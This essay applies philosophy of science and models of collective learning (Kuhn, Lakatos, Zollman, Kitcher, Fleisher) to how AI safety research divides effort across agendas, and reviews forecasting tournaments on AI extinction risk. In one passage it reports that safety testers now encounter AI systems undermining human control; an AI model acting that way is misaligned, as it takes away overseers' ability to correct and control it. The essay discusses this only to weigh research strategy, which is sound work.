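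Thomas Kuhn, a historian and philosopher of science, wanted much more persistence than Popper did. In what he called normal science, researchers take the prevailing theory for granted and work on the puzzles it raises. Kuhn defended this on strategic grounds. Someone who stops to examine every anomaly will seldom get much done, whereas people who work within a theory for a long time eventually learn where it fails, and so where to aim their criticism.

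Kuhn called the pull between commitment to a tradition and willingness to break with it "the essential tension." He noticed that if all scientists applied the same rule to the same evidence, they would all change their minds at the same moment. Before a field accepts a new theory, some people need to develop it while others continue with its rival. Kuhn therefore thought science needed standards loose enough for reasonable people to disagree.

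Rowbottom complains that Kuhn's advice is vague because it doesn't specify what counts as serious trouble for a theory, who should decide, or how long to hold on to it. Rowbottom also thinks that Popper and Kuhn both made the mistake of asking how one scientist should behave and then applying the answer to everyone. A group can let some members develop a theory while others criticize it. It then only has to decide the balance between them, much as a field has to decide how many researchers to assign to each agenda.

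In the broadcast talk *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) proposed a way to judge whether persistence is productive. He thought we should judge a whole research programme rather than a single theory. A programme has a "hard core" of claims that its followers refuse to give up. For Newton's followers, these were the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Around the core is a "protective belt" of other assumptions, which they change when something goes wrong. If a planet strays from its predicted path, a Newtonian checks how the atmosphere bends light, or proposes an unknown planet and calculates where it must be.

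Lakatos did not count anomalies against a research programme, because every programme has them from the start. He called a programme progressive if it led people to predict surprising facts correctly. For example, Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to calculate that a comet would return in seventy-two years, and it did. In a degenerating programme, followers only adjust their theory to fit known facts. His example was Marxism, whose followers explained each failed prediction after the event.

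Lakatos advised leniency towards young programmes, which may take decades to produce anything. He thought researchers could honestly stay with a degenerating programme and try to revive it, as long as they kept the record public. MIRI met this condition only in part, because until it announced that its closed projects had failed, outsiders had no record of predictions and results from which to judge whether the projects were progressing.

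The test is harder to apply to AI safety than to astronomy. Researchers who feared an AI takeover wrote about systems undermining human control when this was still theoretical, and safety testers now encounter such behaviour. Lakatos would probably have counted that as a success for the people who share the fear. But groups that propose quite different remedies expected the same behaviour, so it does little to show which agenda is right. A prediction would be more useful if it followed from one agenda's assumptions and conflicted with another's.

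### One unlucky result

In 2007 the philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, studied these questions with a model that he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. A group of researchers has a known method, whose success rate is no mystery, and a new one that may be better or worse. In each round:

1. Each researcher uses the method that he or she currently expects to do better.
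2. Each sees his or her own results, and those of the colleagues to whom he or she has a link.
3. Each updates by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

Researchers learn nothing about the new method by using the known one. If they all go back to the known method and that is a mistake, they will never find out.

A single round with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Ten researchers each think there is a 60% chance that the new method succeeds 60% of the time and a 40% chance that it succeeds 40% of the time. The known method succeeds 50% of the time. They expect the new method to succeed in (0.6 × 60%) + (0.4 × 40%) = 52% of cases, which is better than 50%, so it is worth trying. One of them goes first and gets 4 successes in 10 trials.

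Each person who sees this result applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the odds that the new method is good by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of the result if the method is good divided by its probability if the method is bad. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and each failure divides it by 1.5, so four successes and six failures give 1.5⁴⁻⁶ = 1.5⁻², or about 0.44. The odds fall from 1.5 to 0.67, and confidence falls from 60% to 40%. The new method now has an expected success rate of 48%, which is worse than the known one.

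If all ten researchers see the result, they all abandon the new method for good. But a method that succeeds 60% of the time has about a 17% chance of producing 4 or fewer successes in 10 trials, so bad luck like this is fairly common.

Now suppose the researchers form a ring in which each sees only the results of their two neighbours. The unlucky researcher and two neighbours give up, but the other seven are still 60% confident and start testing. If the new method is good, a typical result is 6 successes in 10, with a likelihood ratio of 2.25. Each of the two neighbours sees one such result from the colleague on their other side, returns to 60% and starts testing too. The unlucky researcher then sees their results.

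The danger comes from many people acting on very little data. If all ten researchers had tested the new method at the same time and pooled their 100 trials, they would have abandoned a good method less than 2% of the time, even though everyone saw all the results.

Initial differences of opinion do not always keep a group from abandoning a better option. Zollman gives the example of four medical researchers who put the chance that a new treatment is better at 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%. The two most confident test it, and each gets a result that counts slightly against it. Once all four know both results, even the most confident drops to 46%, and nobody tests the treatment again. If the treatment is better, there is a 16% chance of this happening. If the most confident researcher had not heard about the other's result, she would still have been at about 56% and would have run another experiment.

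### Sparse links and stubborn beliefs

Zollman ran the model 10,000 times for each of several networks, and the new method was always the better one. In the ring, each researcher shared results with two neighbours. The wheel added a central researcher who shared results with everyone else. In the complete network, all the researchers shared results with each other. Researchers settled on the better method most often in the ring, less often in the wheel and least often in the complete network. When those in the complete network did settle on it, they did so much faster.

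Zollman then tried every possible network of three to six researchers. The more of the possible links a network had, the less reliable it was, and it did not seem to matter whether one person had far more links than the others. Four of the five most reliable six-person networks had so few links that removing any one would have split the group in two. The five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Across all six-person networks, the chance of success varied only between 80% and 90%, but some networks took several times as long as others. He recommended limiting information if accuracy matters above all else. If speed matters more, or the researchers' first guesses are probably close to the truth, he preferred a well-connected group.

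In 2010 Zollman published a second version, in which the researchers had to learn the success rates of both methods. This let him vary how stubborn they were by changing the strength of their initial opinions, from the equivalent of a handful of earlier trials for a flexible researcher to thousands for a very stubborn one. Stubbornness could substitute for isolation in a complete network, where stubborn researchers saw all the discouraging results but continued with their own method, so the group kept testing both methods until it had enough data. In a sparse network, the same stubbornness did harm because too little evidence reached each researcher to overcome it. Many of these groups had still not agreed after 10,000 rounds, which Zollman counted as failure.

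| | Flexible starting beliefs | Very stubborn starting beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| **Many links** | Fast, but more likely to settle on the worse method | Slower, and usually settles on the better method |
| **Few links** | Slower, and more likely to settle on the better method | Often no agreement at all |

Zollman concluded that a field needs transient diversity, a period in which it keeps several approaches alive before it settles on one. If the period is too short, the field may discard the best approach, and if it never ends, part of the field carries on with a worse one. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends this idea to many other ways of improving a team's solutions, including individual inertia, garbled communication, and sparse networks. These work by widening the search or slowing the spread of solutions through the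 group.

### How often this happens

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) tried a much wider range of numbers in Zollman's model and found that sparse links helped only in a small part of that range. Zollman had thought that the ranking of the networks would hold whatever numbers he used. In his simulations, the known method succeeded 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%. With ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials per round, the ring's advantage over the complete network was below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and gone at 52.5%.

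Large groups gained little from sparse links. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, researchers in a ring always found the better method, and those in a complete network found it 99.12% of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the complete network. Sparse links were useful when the group was small, each round produced little data, and the two methods were nearly equal. Otherwise they only slowed learning, although Rosenstock and colleagues never found a case in this model where they made it less accurate.

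Rosenstock and colleagues also thought it odd to respond to a shortage of data by hiding some of it. A group can instead share all its results and avoid giving up on a method too early, either by including people who keep testing both methods or by requiring a set amount of evidence before rejecting one. Similar effects may exist outside computer simulations. In one laboratory experiment that Rosenstock and colleagues cite, people searching for high payoffs did better in less connected groups when the search was difficult. Zollman (2025), reviewing this kind of research, also concluded that there is no simple relationship between a network's structure and what its members come to believe.

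Historical examples are scarce. Zollman used the case of stomach ulcers, most of which doctors now attribute to a bacterium. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined 1,180 people and found no bacteria in the stomach lining, but his method was unsuited to detecting that bacterium. On the usual account, researchers trusted his study so widely that they gave up the bacterial theory for about thirty years, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it.

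Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, checked this account against papers on the causes of ulcers from the decade before Palmer's study. Of the 162 papers they analysed, 145 contained the word "acid" or a word derived from it, while only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those in any detail. Researchers had evidently lost interest in bacteria before Palmer published. The search covered only English-language papers in one database, but it is better evidence than anyone had offered for the usual account.

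Radomski and colleagues doubt that a replacement will be easy to find. A misleading result that circulates widely also reaches more people who might see what is wrong with it, and the usual outcome is a controversy in which both sides continue their work. The effect Zollman described may still occur, but nobody has shown that it is common enough for a field to plan around.

### Stubbornness that still leaves room for evidence

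Real researchers are often stubborn because of confirmation bias, the tendency to trust evidence that fits what they already believe. Gabriel and O'Connor (2026), in *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, added this bias to a version of Zollman's model in which researchers see all of each other's results but may ignore them. Researchers always accept their own results, but the more surprising they find a colleague's result, the more likely they are to ignore it. If a researcher thought the result had a 10% chance of occurring, they accept it 56% of the time if mildly biased and 32% of the time if more biased.

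Groups with more of this bias settled on the better method more often. Those who favoured the better method ignored some early bad results and kept testing it, and eventually persuaded the others with their data. But groups with more bias took longer to agree. Without bias, every group agreed within 10,000 rounds. At the highest level of bias in the chapter, Gabriel and O'Connor ran the simulations for 30,000 rounds to get more than 95% of groups to agree. They suggest that a group that must choose a decent option soon may do better with less stubbornness, even though this makes it less likely to find the best one.

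The benefit also depended on everyone remaining open to persuasion. In another version, researchers always rejected results that seemed too improbable to them, and some groups split permanently into camps that ignored each other's data. Shlegeris had argued that more public discussion would hardly change MIRI's beliefs. A field can benefit from a group that is hard to persuade, but much less if nothing could persuade it.

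In a talk about a related model, Zollman also described a community of biased scientists who did better than unbiased ones, but he found that small changes in such a community's social structure could take its results from excellent to abysmal. Anyone who wanted to encourage bias for the good of a field would have to know a great deal about who talks to whom. It is probably safer to ask some researchers to keep working on an unpopular approach while judging the evidence as fairly as they can.

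### Do the assumptions hold in AI safety?

In some ways, alignment research resembles the narrow set of conditions in Zollman's model under which sparse links help. Many agendas have few researchers, the data are limited, and it is hard to tell which approach is better. But there is a more important difference. Researchers in the model can test the new method directly whenever they like, and enough tests will reveal the truth, while alignment researchers mostly test stand-ins for the systems that worry them.

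Suppose experiments on present models are so weak a guide that a good agenda succeeds in 52% of them and a bad one in 48%. Four successes in ten then lower a researcher's confidence in the agenda from 60% to 56%, which is not enough to make anyone give it up. If the agenda is good and succeeds at the expected rate, raising confidence from 60% to 95% takes about 800 trials, compared with about 30 when the success rates are 60% and 40%, as in the earlier example. A field with such weak evidence is unlikely to drop a good agenda because of one bad result, but it may keep a bad one for a very long time. Its researchers may still crowd into a single agenda for the jobs and grants, and restricting the flow of results would do little to prevent that.

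Time is also short if the people who expect very advanced AI within a few years are right. A field that would reach the correct answer in 1,977 rounds gains nothing from its accuracy if it has to act after 100. This seems to favour open sharing and a readiness to change course. But the usual reason for accepting a quick decision is that a decent option will do, and people who fear an existential catastrophe may think only a very good one would prevent it. They would want both speed and accuracy, but in Zollman's simulations a group could rarely get more of one without losing some of the other.

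MIRI's secrecy went further than anything Zollman recommended. He wanted groups with few links, but not none, because a researcher who discovers that a neglected method works has to be able to tell somebody. If MIRI's closed projects had gone well, nobody outside MIRI could have learned from them until it released the results. MIRI also had unusually firm convictions, and groups with strong convictions and few links did worst in Zollman's simulations. The comparison is loose because his result concerns a whole community of stubborn, poorly connected researchers, whereas most safety groups continued to publish.

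In Zollman's work, researchers exchange only experimental results and never point out mistakes in one another's reasoning. The work therefore offers some support for a group that persists after disappointing results, but hardly any for one that avoids critics of its assumptions. More trials can correct for a run of bad luck, but not for a flaw that a critic finds in an argument.

Keeping researchers apart does not protect them from an error they all share. In Zollman's model, one researcher's bad luck does not affect the results of another's experiments, so errors tend to cancel out as data accumulate. Many safety researchers share assumptions and rely on the same tests, so their errors may not cancel out.

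The problem is worse when AI agents do the research. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, points out that supposedly separate agents may share an underlying model, training data and systematic errors, so their agreement may provide little independent evidence. They also exchange information quickly, which can amplify an early mistake. Törnberg suggests choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each reviewer's judgement before they see the others'.

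## Spreading effort across several agendas

The researchers in Zollman's simulations keep two methods in use because they hold different opinions or have seen different results. The philosopher Philip Kitcher asked whether a field should back a less promising approach even when everyone has the same evidence and agrees which approach is best.

### Backing the second-best approach

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists in 1787 choosing between Antoine Lavoisier's new chemistry and the old theory that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. The evidence favours the old theory by 51% to 49% until Lavoisier does an experiment that reverses the figures. As the news spreads, every rational chemist changes sides. No chemist has reasoned badly, but the whole profession has backed a theory that was barely ahead, and then its rival. Anyone in charge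 of all the chemists would have wanted some of them working on each theory.

Kitcher also gave real cases, such as continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces. Alexander du Toit and a few other geologists kept developing the theory, which the field later accepted. Kitcher thought geology was better off for their persistence, even if they were being unreasonable.

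The argument depends on how much each extra person adds. Kitcher gave each approach a curve that relates its chance of success to the number of people working on it. The curve starts at zero and levels off at the chance of success the approach would have with unlimited effort. Once the curve for the best approach has nearly levelled off, another person may do more good working on a different one.

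### An example with 20 researchers

Suppose agenda A succeeds with probability 0.6*n*/(*n* + 10) when *n* people work on it, and agenda B with probability 0.3*m*/(*m* + 10) when *m* people do. In this invented example, the probability of success can approach 60% for A and 30% for B, and ten people get either agenda halfway to its limit. At most one agenda can succeed, so the field's chance of success is the sum of the two probabilities.

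| People on A | People on B | A succeeds | B succeeds | Either succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 40.0% | 0% | 40.0% |
| 17 | 3 | 37.8% | 6.9% | 44.7% |
| 13 | 7 | 33.9% | 12.4% | 46.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 30.0% | 15.0% | 45.0% |
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The twentieth person on A adds 0.7 percentage points, while the first person on B adds 2.7. The best split is 13 people on A and 7 on B, but anything from 10 to 17 on A does nearly as well, so the field doesn't have to get the numbers exactly right. It would be worth putting one researcher on B even if its ceiling were only 8%.

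The best split also depends on the size of the group. If there were only five researchers, all of them should work on A, and a sixth should work on B.

The answer reverses if an agenda needs a minimum number of people. Suppose the curves stay the same, except that neither agenda has any chance with fewer than 15 people. Splitting the field 13 and 7 now guarantees failure, while putting all 20 on A still gives a 40% chance of success. With 30 researchers, splitting makes sense again, because 15 on each gives 54%, compared with 45% for all 30 on A. Kitcher found the same pattern with approaches that progress slowly until enough people join. If an approach needs the whole workforce or more to reach its ceiling, everyone should work on the better one.

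Some AI safety agendas probably resemble the first example and others the second. Two or three mathematicians can make progress on a theoretical problem, but a team that has to train large models may achieve nothing below a certain size. Giving ten such teams a tenth of what each needs doesn't hedge a funder's risk, because all ten may be too small to produce anything.

Kitcher worked out a separate condition for choosing between rival theories, which takes account of urgency. Let *q*₁ and *q*₂ be the probabilities of the two theories, which add up to 1. The field gains *u*₁ if everyone works on the true theory and loses *u*₁ if everyone works on the false one. If it divides its efforts and this settles the dispute, it gains a smaller amount, *u*₂. Finally, *p* is the chance that a true theory overcomes its present difficulties when enough people work on it. Dividing the field is better if

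*p* × *u*₂ > (*q*₁ − *q*₂) × *u*₁.

If the theories are 55% and 45% likely and *u*₂ is half of *u*₁, dividing is better whenever *p* is above 20%. If they are 80% and 20% likely, no value of *p* makes dividing better. So the case for dividing is weak when one theory is much more likely than the other or when prompt action is very valuable, as it would be to someone who expects dangerous AI soon.

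But that person may not accept Kitcher's other figures. If working on the wrong theory does four times as much harm as working on the right one does good, putting all effort into the 80% theory has an expected value of zero, and dividing effort looks better again. Kitcher treated an unresolved dispute as harmless, though, which is hard to believe if there is a deadline.

### What leads people to divide up

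Researchers who only want to be right themselves will all choose A, but Kitcher noticed that ambition could spread them out. Suppose the successful agenda earns a prize and everyone working on it has an equal chance of winning. With all 20 on A, each has a 2% chance. The first person to move to B would have a 2.7% chance. People keep moving until 17 are on A and 3 are on B, at which point nobody would gain by switching. The field's chance of success is then 44.7%, most of the way from 40% to the best possible 46.3%.

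Ambition does less to spread researchers across agendas when each agenda needs a minimum number of people, since nobody gains by leaving A on their own. Kitcher suggested that laboratory directors could help by taking their staff with them. But in the example with 30 researchers, even a director with 14 staff would have reason to stay. If all 15 moved to B, each person's chance of the prize would fall from 1.5% to 1.2%, although the field's chance of success would rise from 45% to 54%. A funder that cared about the field could pay them to move.

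Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used similar reasoning to explain why scientists give nearly all the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first. He compared this custom with a scheme that rewards people for how much they add to their own project's chance of success. In the first example, that scheme would produce the best split, 13 and 7. But often two projects can both succeed, and the second success is worth little. If A and B were independent and could both succeed, the best split would be 15 and 5, because some of B's successes would only duplicate A's. Giving the latecomer no credit moves people toward that split by making the less promising project less attractive.

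Other philosophers have found several problems with this account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Epistemology*, Zollman pointed out in 2018 that people who want the truth and do not mind who finds it will divide up among different approaches without needing a prize. Researchers who fear an existential catastrophe should be in that position, since a solution would save them no matter who discovered it.

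Rewarding the first discovery also discourages people from checking it. Scientists at the biotechnology company Amgen tried to repeat 53 landmark cancer studies and succeeded with only 11% of them (Romero 2017, *Novelty vs. Replicability*). Other scientists had cited the papers they couldn't repeat about as often as the rest. If researchers spread out in search of credit, their field may end up with many agendas and few confirmed results.

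To divide up well, researchers also have to know what everyone else is doing. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two projects with the same ceiling and reward, one of which needed more people to reach that ceiling. The scientists divided up well when they could see everyone's choices. When their range of vision was cut by about half, most of them worked on the easier project, and when it was shorter still, nobody worked on the harder one. They also divided up less well when they disagreed about how hard the projects were.

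Muldoon and Weisberg also doubt that a project has a real 30% chance of success. Its assumptions are either sound or not, so the figure is better understood as a bet the community is willing to make. This is a serious problem in AI safety, where MIRI and its critics would bet very differently on the same agenda.

### Who should hedge

A field can spread its effort across several agendas even if each person and laboratory in it works on only one. Suppose 13 people work on agenda A, two work on agenda B, and a new laboratory has five researchers to assign. The field does best if all five join B. Splitting them between the two agendas would seem more balanced, but it would leave the field slightly worse off.

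A company that builds advanced AI has a stronger reason to pursue several safety agendas itself. It has to make its own systems safe, and it cannot count on a method that belongs to a competitor or that its engineers have never tried. It also employs enough people to run several teams of a useful size.

Funders can hedge most easily because they don't have to believe in any single agenda or learn to work on it. Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI was reasonable for a sceptical funder with other grants, but someone who shared its doubts and had only one career might have chosen a different agenda. A good funder also has to consider what others already support, because five funders who each divide their money in the same sensible proportions will all neglect the same agendas.

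One person gains little by splitting the week between two agendas that each take years to learn. It is more practical to work on one and keep up the skills needed to switch to another.

### Working on an agenda that will probably fail

Someone still has to work on B, which has a 12% chance of success with seven people working on it. It would be odd to ask them to believe B will succeed, but people who openly expect to fail may not defend it very hard.

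In *Rational Endorsement*, the philosopher Will Fleisher describes an attitude that could suit AI safety researchers. His example is Ellie, an entomologist studying a brightly coloured moth. Most of her colleagues think its colours warn predators that it is toxic. Ellie also thinks this explanation is more likely, but hardly anyone is studying the alternative, that the moths use the colours to signal to one another. She defends the signalling theory in print and plans her research around it, though outside work she admits that she does not believe it.

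In Fleisher's terms, Ellie endorses the theory. Someone who endorses a claim within a field of research typically:

- asserts it, or expresses commitment to it in some other way
- accepts an obligation to defend it
- uses it as a premise in further reasoning
- plans research partly around it
- stays committed to it despite setbacks
- considers it possible, in that he or she does not know it to be false
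- aims to help the field's inquiry succeed

People should not believe a claim they think is probably false, but they can sensibly endorse it. A theory's neglect is a reason to work on it, but hardly a reason to think it true. Kitcher had considered separating belief from pursuit, but thought that someone who simply wanted true beliefs would have no reason to pursue the less likely theory. Fleisher replies that researchers can also want the field to find the truth, so they can choose the project where they would contribute most.

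Critics have called endorsement insincere. Fleisher, in *A Defense of Endorsement*, answers that nobody is deceived if the audience understands what kind of statement it is hearing. Researchers expect others to believe them when they report experimental results, but expect an argument when they defend a controversial theory at a conference. He thinks people should rely on what they actually believe, rather than what they endorse, when they bet, build things or advise governments.

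These settings are hard to keep apart in AI safety. Researchers often publish on open forums, where journalists, officials and donors may read an argument meant for colleagues. Fleisher concedes that such confusion is possible, and wants people outside a field to understand better how its members argue. A company may also ask the people who developed a safety method whether it is good enough to release a model. Someone who works on B can defend it at a workshop, but must tell the company, or a funder who asks, that it has only about a 12% chance of working.

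Staying motivated is another difficulty. Fleisher counts enthusiasm as a good reason for choosing a project, since people work harder on what they enjoy. But enthusiasm may not survive years of expecting to fail. MIRI's leaders turned away from their closed projects when they lost hope in them. Researchers who become more optimistic to stay motivated will have moved from endorsing the agenda to believing in it, without new evidence.

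Endorsement also gives people little guidance about when to stop working on an agenda. It requires only that they not know the theory is false, and without a decisive experiment, hardly any alignment agenda would fail that test. A better rule is to leave when their work would clearly add more elsewhere.

To apply that rule, people need to know what they believe and why. In *Some thoughts on deference and inside-view models* (2020), Buck Shlegeris accepted that it is sometimes reasonable to believe something because of a heuristic argument, which makes a conclusion plausible without proving every step. He advised people to keep track of the steps they had not worked through or were taking on faith. A newcomer who joins an agenda because respected researchers recommend it could then see which of its assumptions they have accepted on trust. If most newcomers trust the same few people, the field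 contains far fewer independent judgements than researchers.

### How AI safety researchers have spread out

Researchers have long argued for variety in AI safety research. In 2017 Victoria Krakovna, a safety researcher at DeepMind, recommended a portfolio of research in which different teams would start from different assumptions. Nobody knew how advanced AI would work, and she wanted at least some of the assumptions to turn out to be right.

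The large AI companies now do something like this with their many safety teams. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company's teams cover different possibilities unless it publishes its plan, as Google DeepMind has.

Effort in the field is concentrated on iterative alignment, which has more than 500 full-time researchers. If the invented curve for agenda A applied to it, the five-hundredth person would add about 0.002 percentage points to its chance of success. Nobody knows the real curve, and work on large models may need hundreds of people. But companies also have a commercial reason to pay for this agenda, because a model that does what its users ask is a better product. The number of people working on it is therefore weak evidence of how many would do so in a well-planned field.

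Lists of agendas like Arb Research's supply some of the information that the scientists in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulations lacked. The counts of people working on each agenda are rough, but a researcher choosing where to work mainly needs to know whether an agenda has five people or 500.

### Agendas that share an assumption

Variety helps only if the agendas can fail for different reasons. In 2022 Soares reviewed the plans of many other alignment researchers and argued that most did not address what he saw as the central difficulty. He expected that an AI system's abilities would at some point suddenly extend to many new situations while its good behaviour would not. If he is right, dozens of agendas could all fail at the same moment. A similar objection applies to MIRI's own research, since its several lines of work after 2017 all came from one view of the problem.

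In the earlier example, suppose A and B both depend on the assumption that methods tested on present models will still work on much stronger ones, and the chances given earlier apply only if this is true. Agenda C works only if that assumption is false, in which case it succeeds with probability 0.5*c*/(*c* + 10) when *c* people work on it.

| Chance that the shared assumption is true | Success with 13 on A and 7 on B | Best split among A, B and C | Success with that split |
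|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 32.4% | 12, 5 and 3 | 33.4% |
| 40% | 18.5% | 8, 2 and 10 | 27.7% |

C adds only one percentage point if the shared assumption is probably true, but should get half the field's effort if it is probably false. The dispute between Soares and the people he criticised is therefore mostly about how likely their shared assumptions are to hold, which counting agendas cannot settle.

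Researchers may also drift towards assumptions that make their work easier. Someone who thinks an agenda can succeed only if AI progress is slow may reasonably decide to work on the case where it is slow. But the agenda may also need models to be poor at deception and companies to cooperate. If the three conditions are independent and each has a 50% chance, the work matters in only one case out of eight. The same assumptions will appeal to many researchers, especially if they allow experiments on models that already exist. Each researcher can then sincerely claim to be hedging against the others' mistakes while the difficult cases go unstudied.

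### Comparing assumptions and goals

One response is to study the assumptions directly. *Disagreements about Alignment*, a forum post, observes that in science, experiments usually eliminate bad theories without anyone planning it. Alignment researchers cannot rely on this because they disagree about how much they can learn about stronger systems from tests on present ones. The most optimistic think that a method that works now will probably keep working, while the most pessimistic think that its success now is no evidence about stronger systems. The post therefore recommends putting some effort into "steering" (comparing the foundations of different agendas) as well as "rowing" (making progress within one of them).

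The question is whether researchers could agree that a given agenda, if it succeeded, would contribute meaningfully to aligning an AI system as capable as people, even if they disagree about which agenda is most promising. Answering it would help them notice when two agendas depend on the same thing.

The example gives some idea of what such work could be worth. Suppose the field thinks the shared assumption has a 70% chance of being true when the right figure is 40%. It then puts 3 people on C instead of 10, and its real chance of success is 24.0%. If one of the 20 stopped other research and discovered the mistake, the remaining 19 could reach 26.9%. If there was no mistake, losing that person would lower the chance of success by 0.9 percentage points. Sending someone to check is therefore worthwhile if there is at least a one in four chance that the field is mistaken in this way and that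 the person would discover the mistake and persuade the others. Persuading them may be the harder part, since the post's author was unsure whether a conference on assumptions would produce anything except frustration.

A field may also be wrong about its goal. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025), Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues argue that AI researchers should pursue many specific goals instead of "artificial general intelligence", a term researchers don't agree on how to define. They point out that luck and incentives can lead a field to neglect good ideas. For example, the AI industry invested heavily in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules, while few people worked on deep learning.

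Their argument is about AI research in general, but it also applies to portfolios of alignment research, which usually hedge against being wrong about the method but not against being wrong about the main danger. A field that spreads its people over ten ways of preventing an AI takeover, for example, has not hedged against the main danger being something else. Kitcher's calculation can't be used to work out how many people should work on each danger, because he assumed for simplicity that everyone had the same goal. He recognised that scientists who want different things may disagree about the best way to divide the work.

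People who think a takeover would be far worse than any other harm will want most of the field to work on preventing it, whatever others prefer. They can also point to the example in which an agenda needs 15 people to have any chance of succeeding. If 20 researchers put five people on each of four such agendas, all four would fail.

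## How far debate moves experts and forecasters

The best way to divide a field's effort depends on how likely each agenda's assumptions are to be true, so researchers would waste less time if they could settle those odds by argument. Shlegeris doubted that they could, which was one of his reasons for defending MIRI's closed research. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, has run two projects measuring how much argument changed the views of people who disagreed about AI risk.

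### The tournament of 2022

From June to October 2022, 169 people took part in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI or other possible threats to humanity, such as nuclear war, climate change or pandemics. Hadshar, who wrote about the tournament with the institute, describes four stages of deliberation. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes. The organisers hoped to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, the two groups should have been able to converge on good predictions.

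Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that experts and superforecasters did not converge on AI. Neither group materially moved the other in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. Experts were also more pessimistic than superforecasters about other threats, but the gaps were smaller.

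Critics of the tournament thought it was not a fair test. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and extinction before, and had a dozen other questions to discuss at the same time. Peter McCluskey, a participant quoted in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), had the opposite problem. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent AI advances were hype, and when he met some, he was unprepared to explain why he disagreed.

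### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) compares those answers with the forecasts. Both the experts and the superforecasters had underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more.

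| What happened | Probability experts gave it | Probability superforecasters gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

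Experts gave each of these four outcomes at least twice the probability that superforecasters did. But all four reflect the same run of progress in language models, so they are weaker evidence than four separate successes would be. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both were too optimistic about climate technology, for example. Individual forecasters generally did no better than a simple extrapolation of the current trend.

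Participants who had forecast the near future well were no more or less worried about the long-term risks than those who had forecast it badly. So the results so far do little to help an outsider decide whose view of extinction risk to trust.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven concerned participants

In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree try to agree on what evidence would decide between them. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The institute found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and through a wider search.

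The two groups argued on an online forum for eight weeks. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and then looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds about the larger dispute. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls and intervened when forum discussions became combative. The sceptics also received essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 for the median concerned participant.

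Everyone forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year throughout.

The median sceptic's forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. The gap in percentage points shrank by a fifth, almost entirely because the concerned median fell. The concerned median was still about 170 times the sceptical one, down from 250 times. The sceptics as a group may not have become more worried, since their mean forecast fell from 0.54% to 0.46%.

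Many participants who changed their minds did not credit the other side's arguments. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously after GPT-4's release that spring. A fourth said the discussions had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over but people survive for some time. A fifth had found new evidence about how other human species fared after *Homo sapiens* arrived, and the sixth gave no reason.

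Some sceptics changed their forecasts in response to the discussion, but too little to affect the median much. One initially forecast one in 100 million. During a call, this participant estimated that events in the next seven years had about an even chance of changing the forecast, almost certainly upwards. That implied the forecast was already too low, so the participant multiplied it by ten. Another doubled their forecast because most other people's were higher.

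### Scoring a crux

The participants and researchers proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of the best and spent about an hour on each of four. Rosenberg and colleagues scored these questions on two measures. Value of information is how much one person expects to learn about the risk from the answer. Value of discrimination is how much closer two people expect their views of the risk to be once they both know the answer.

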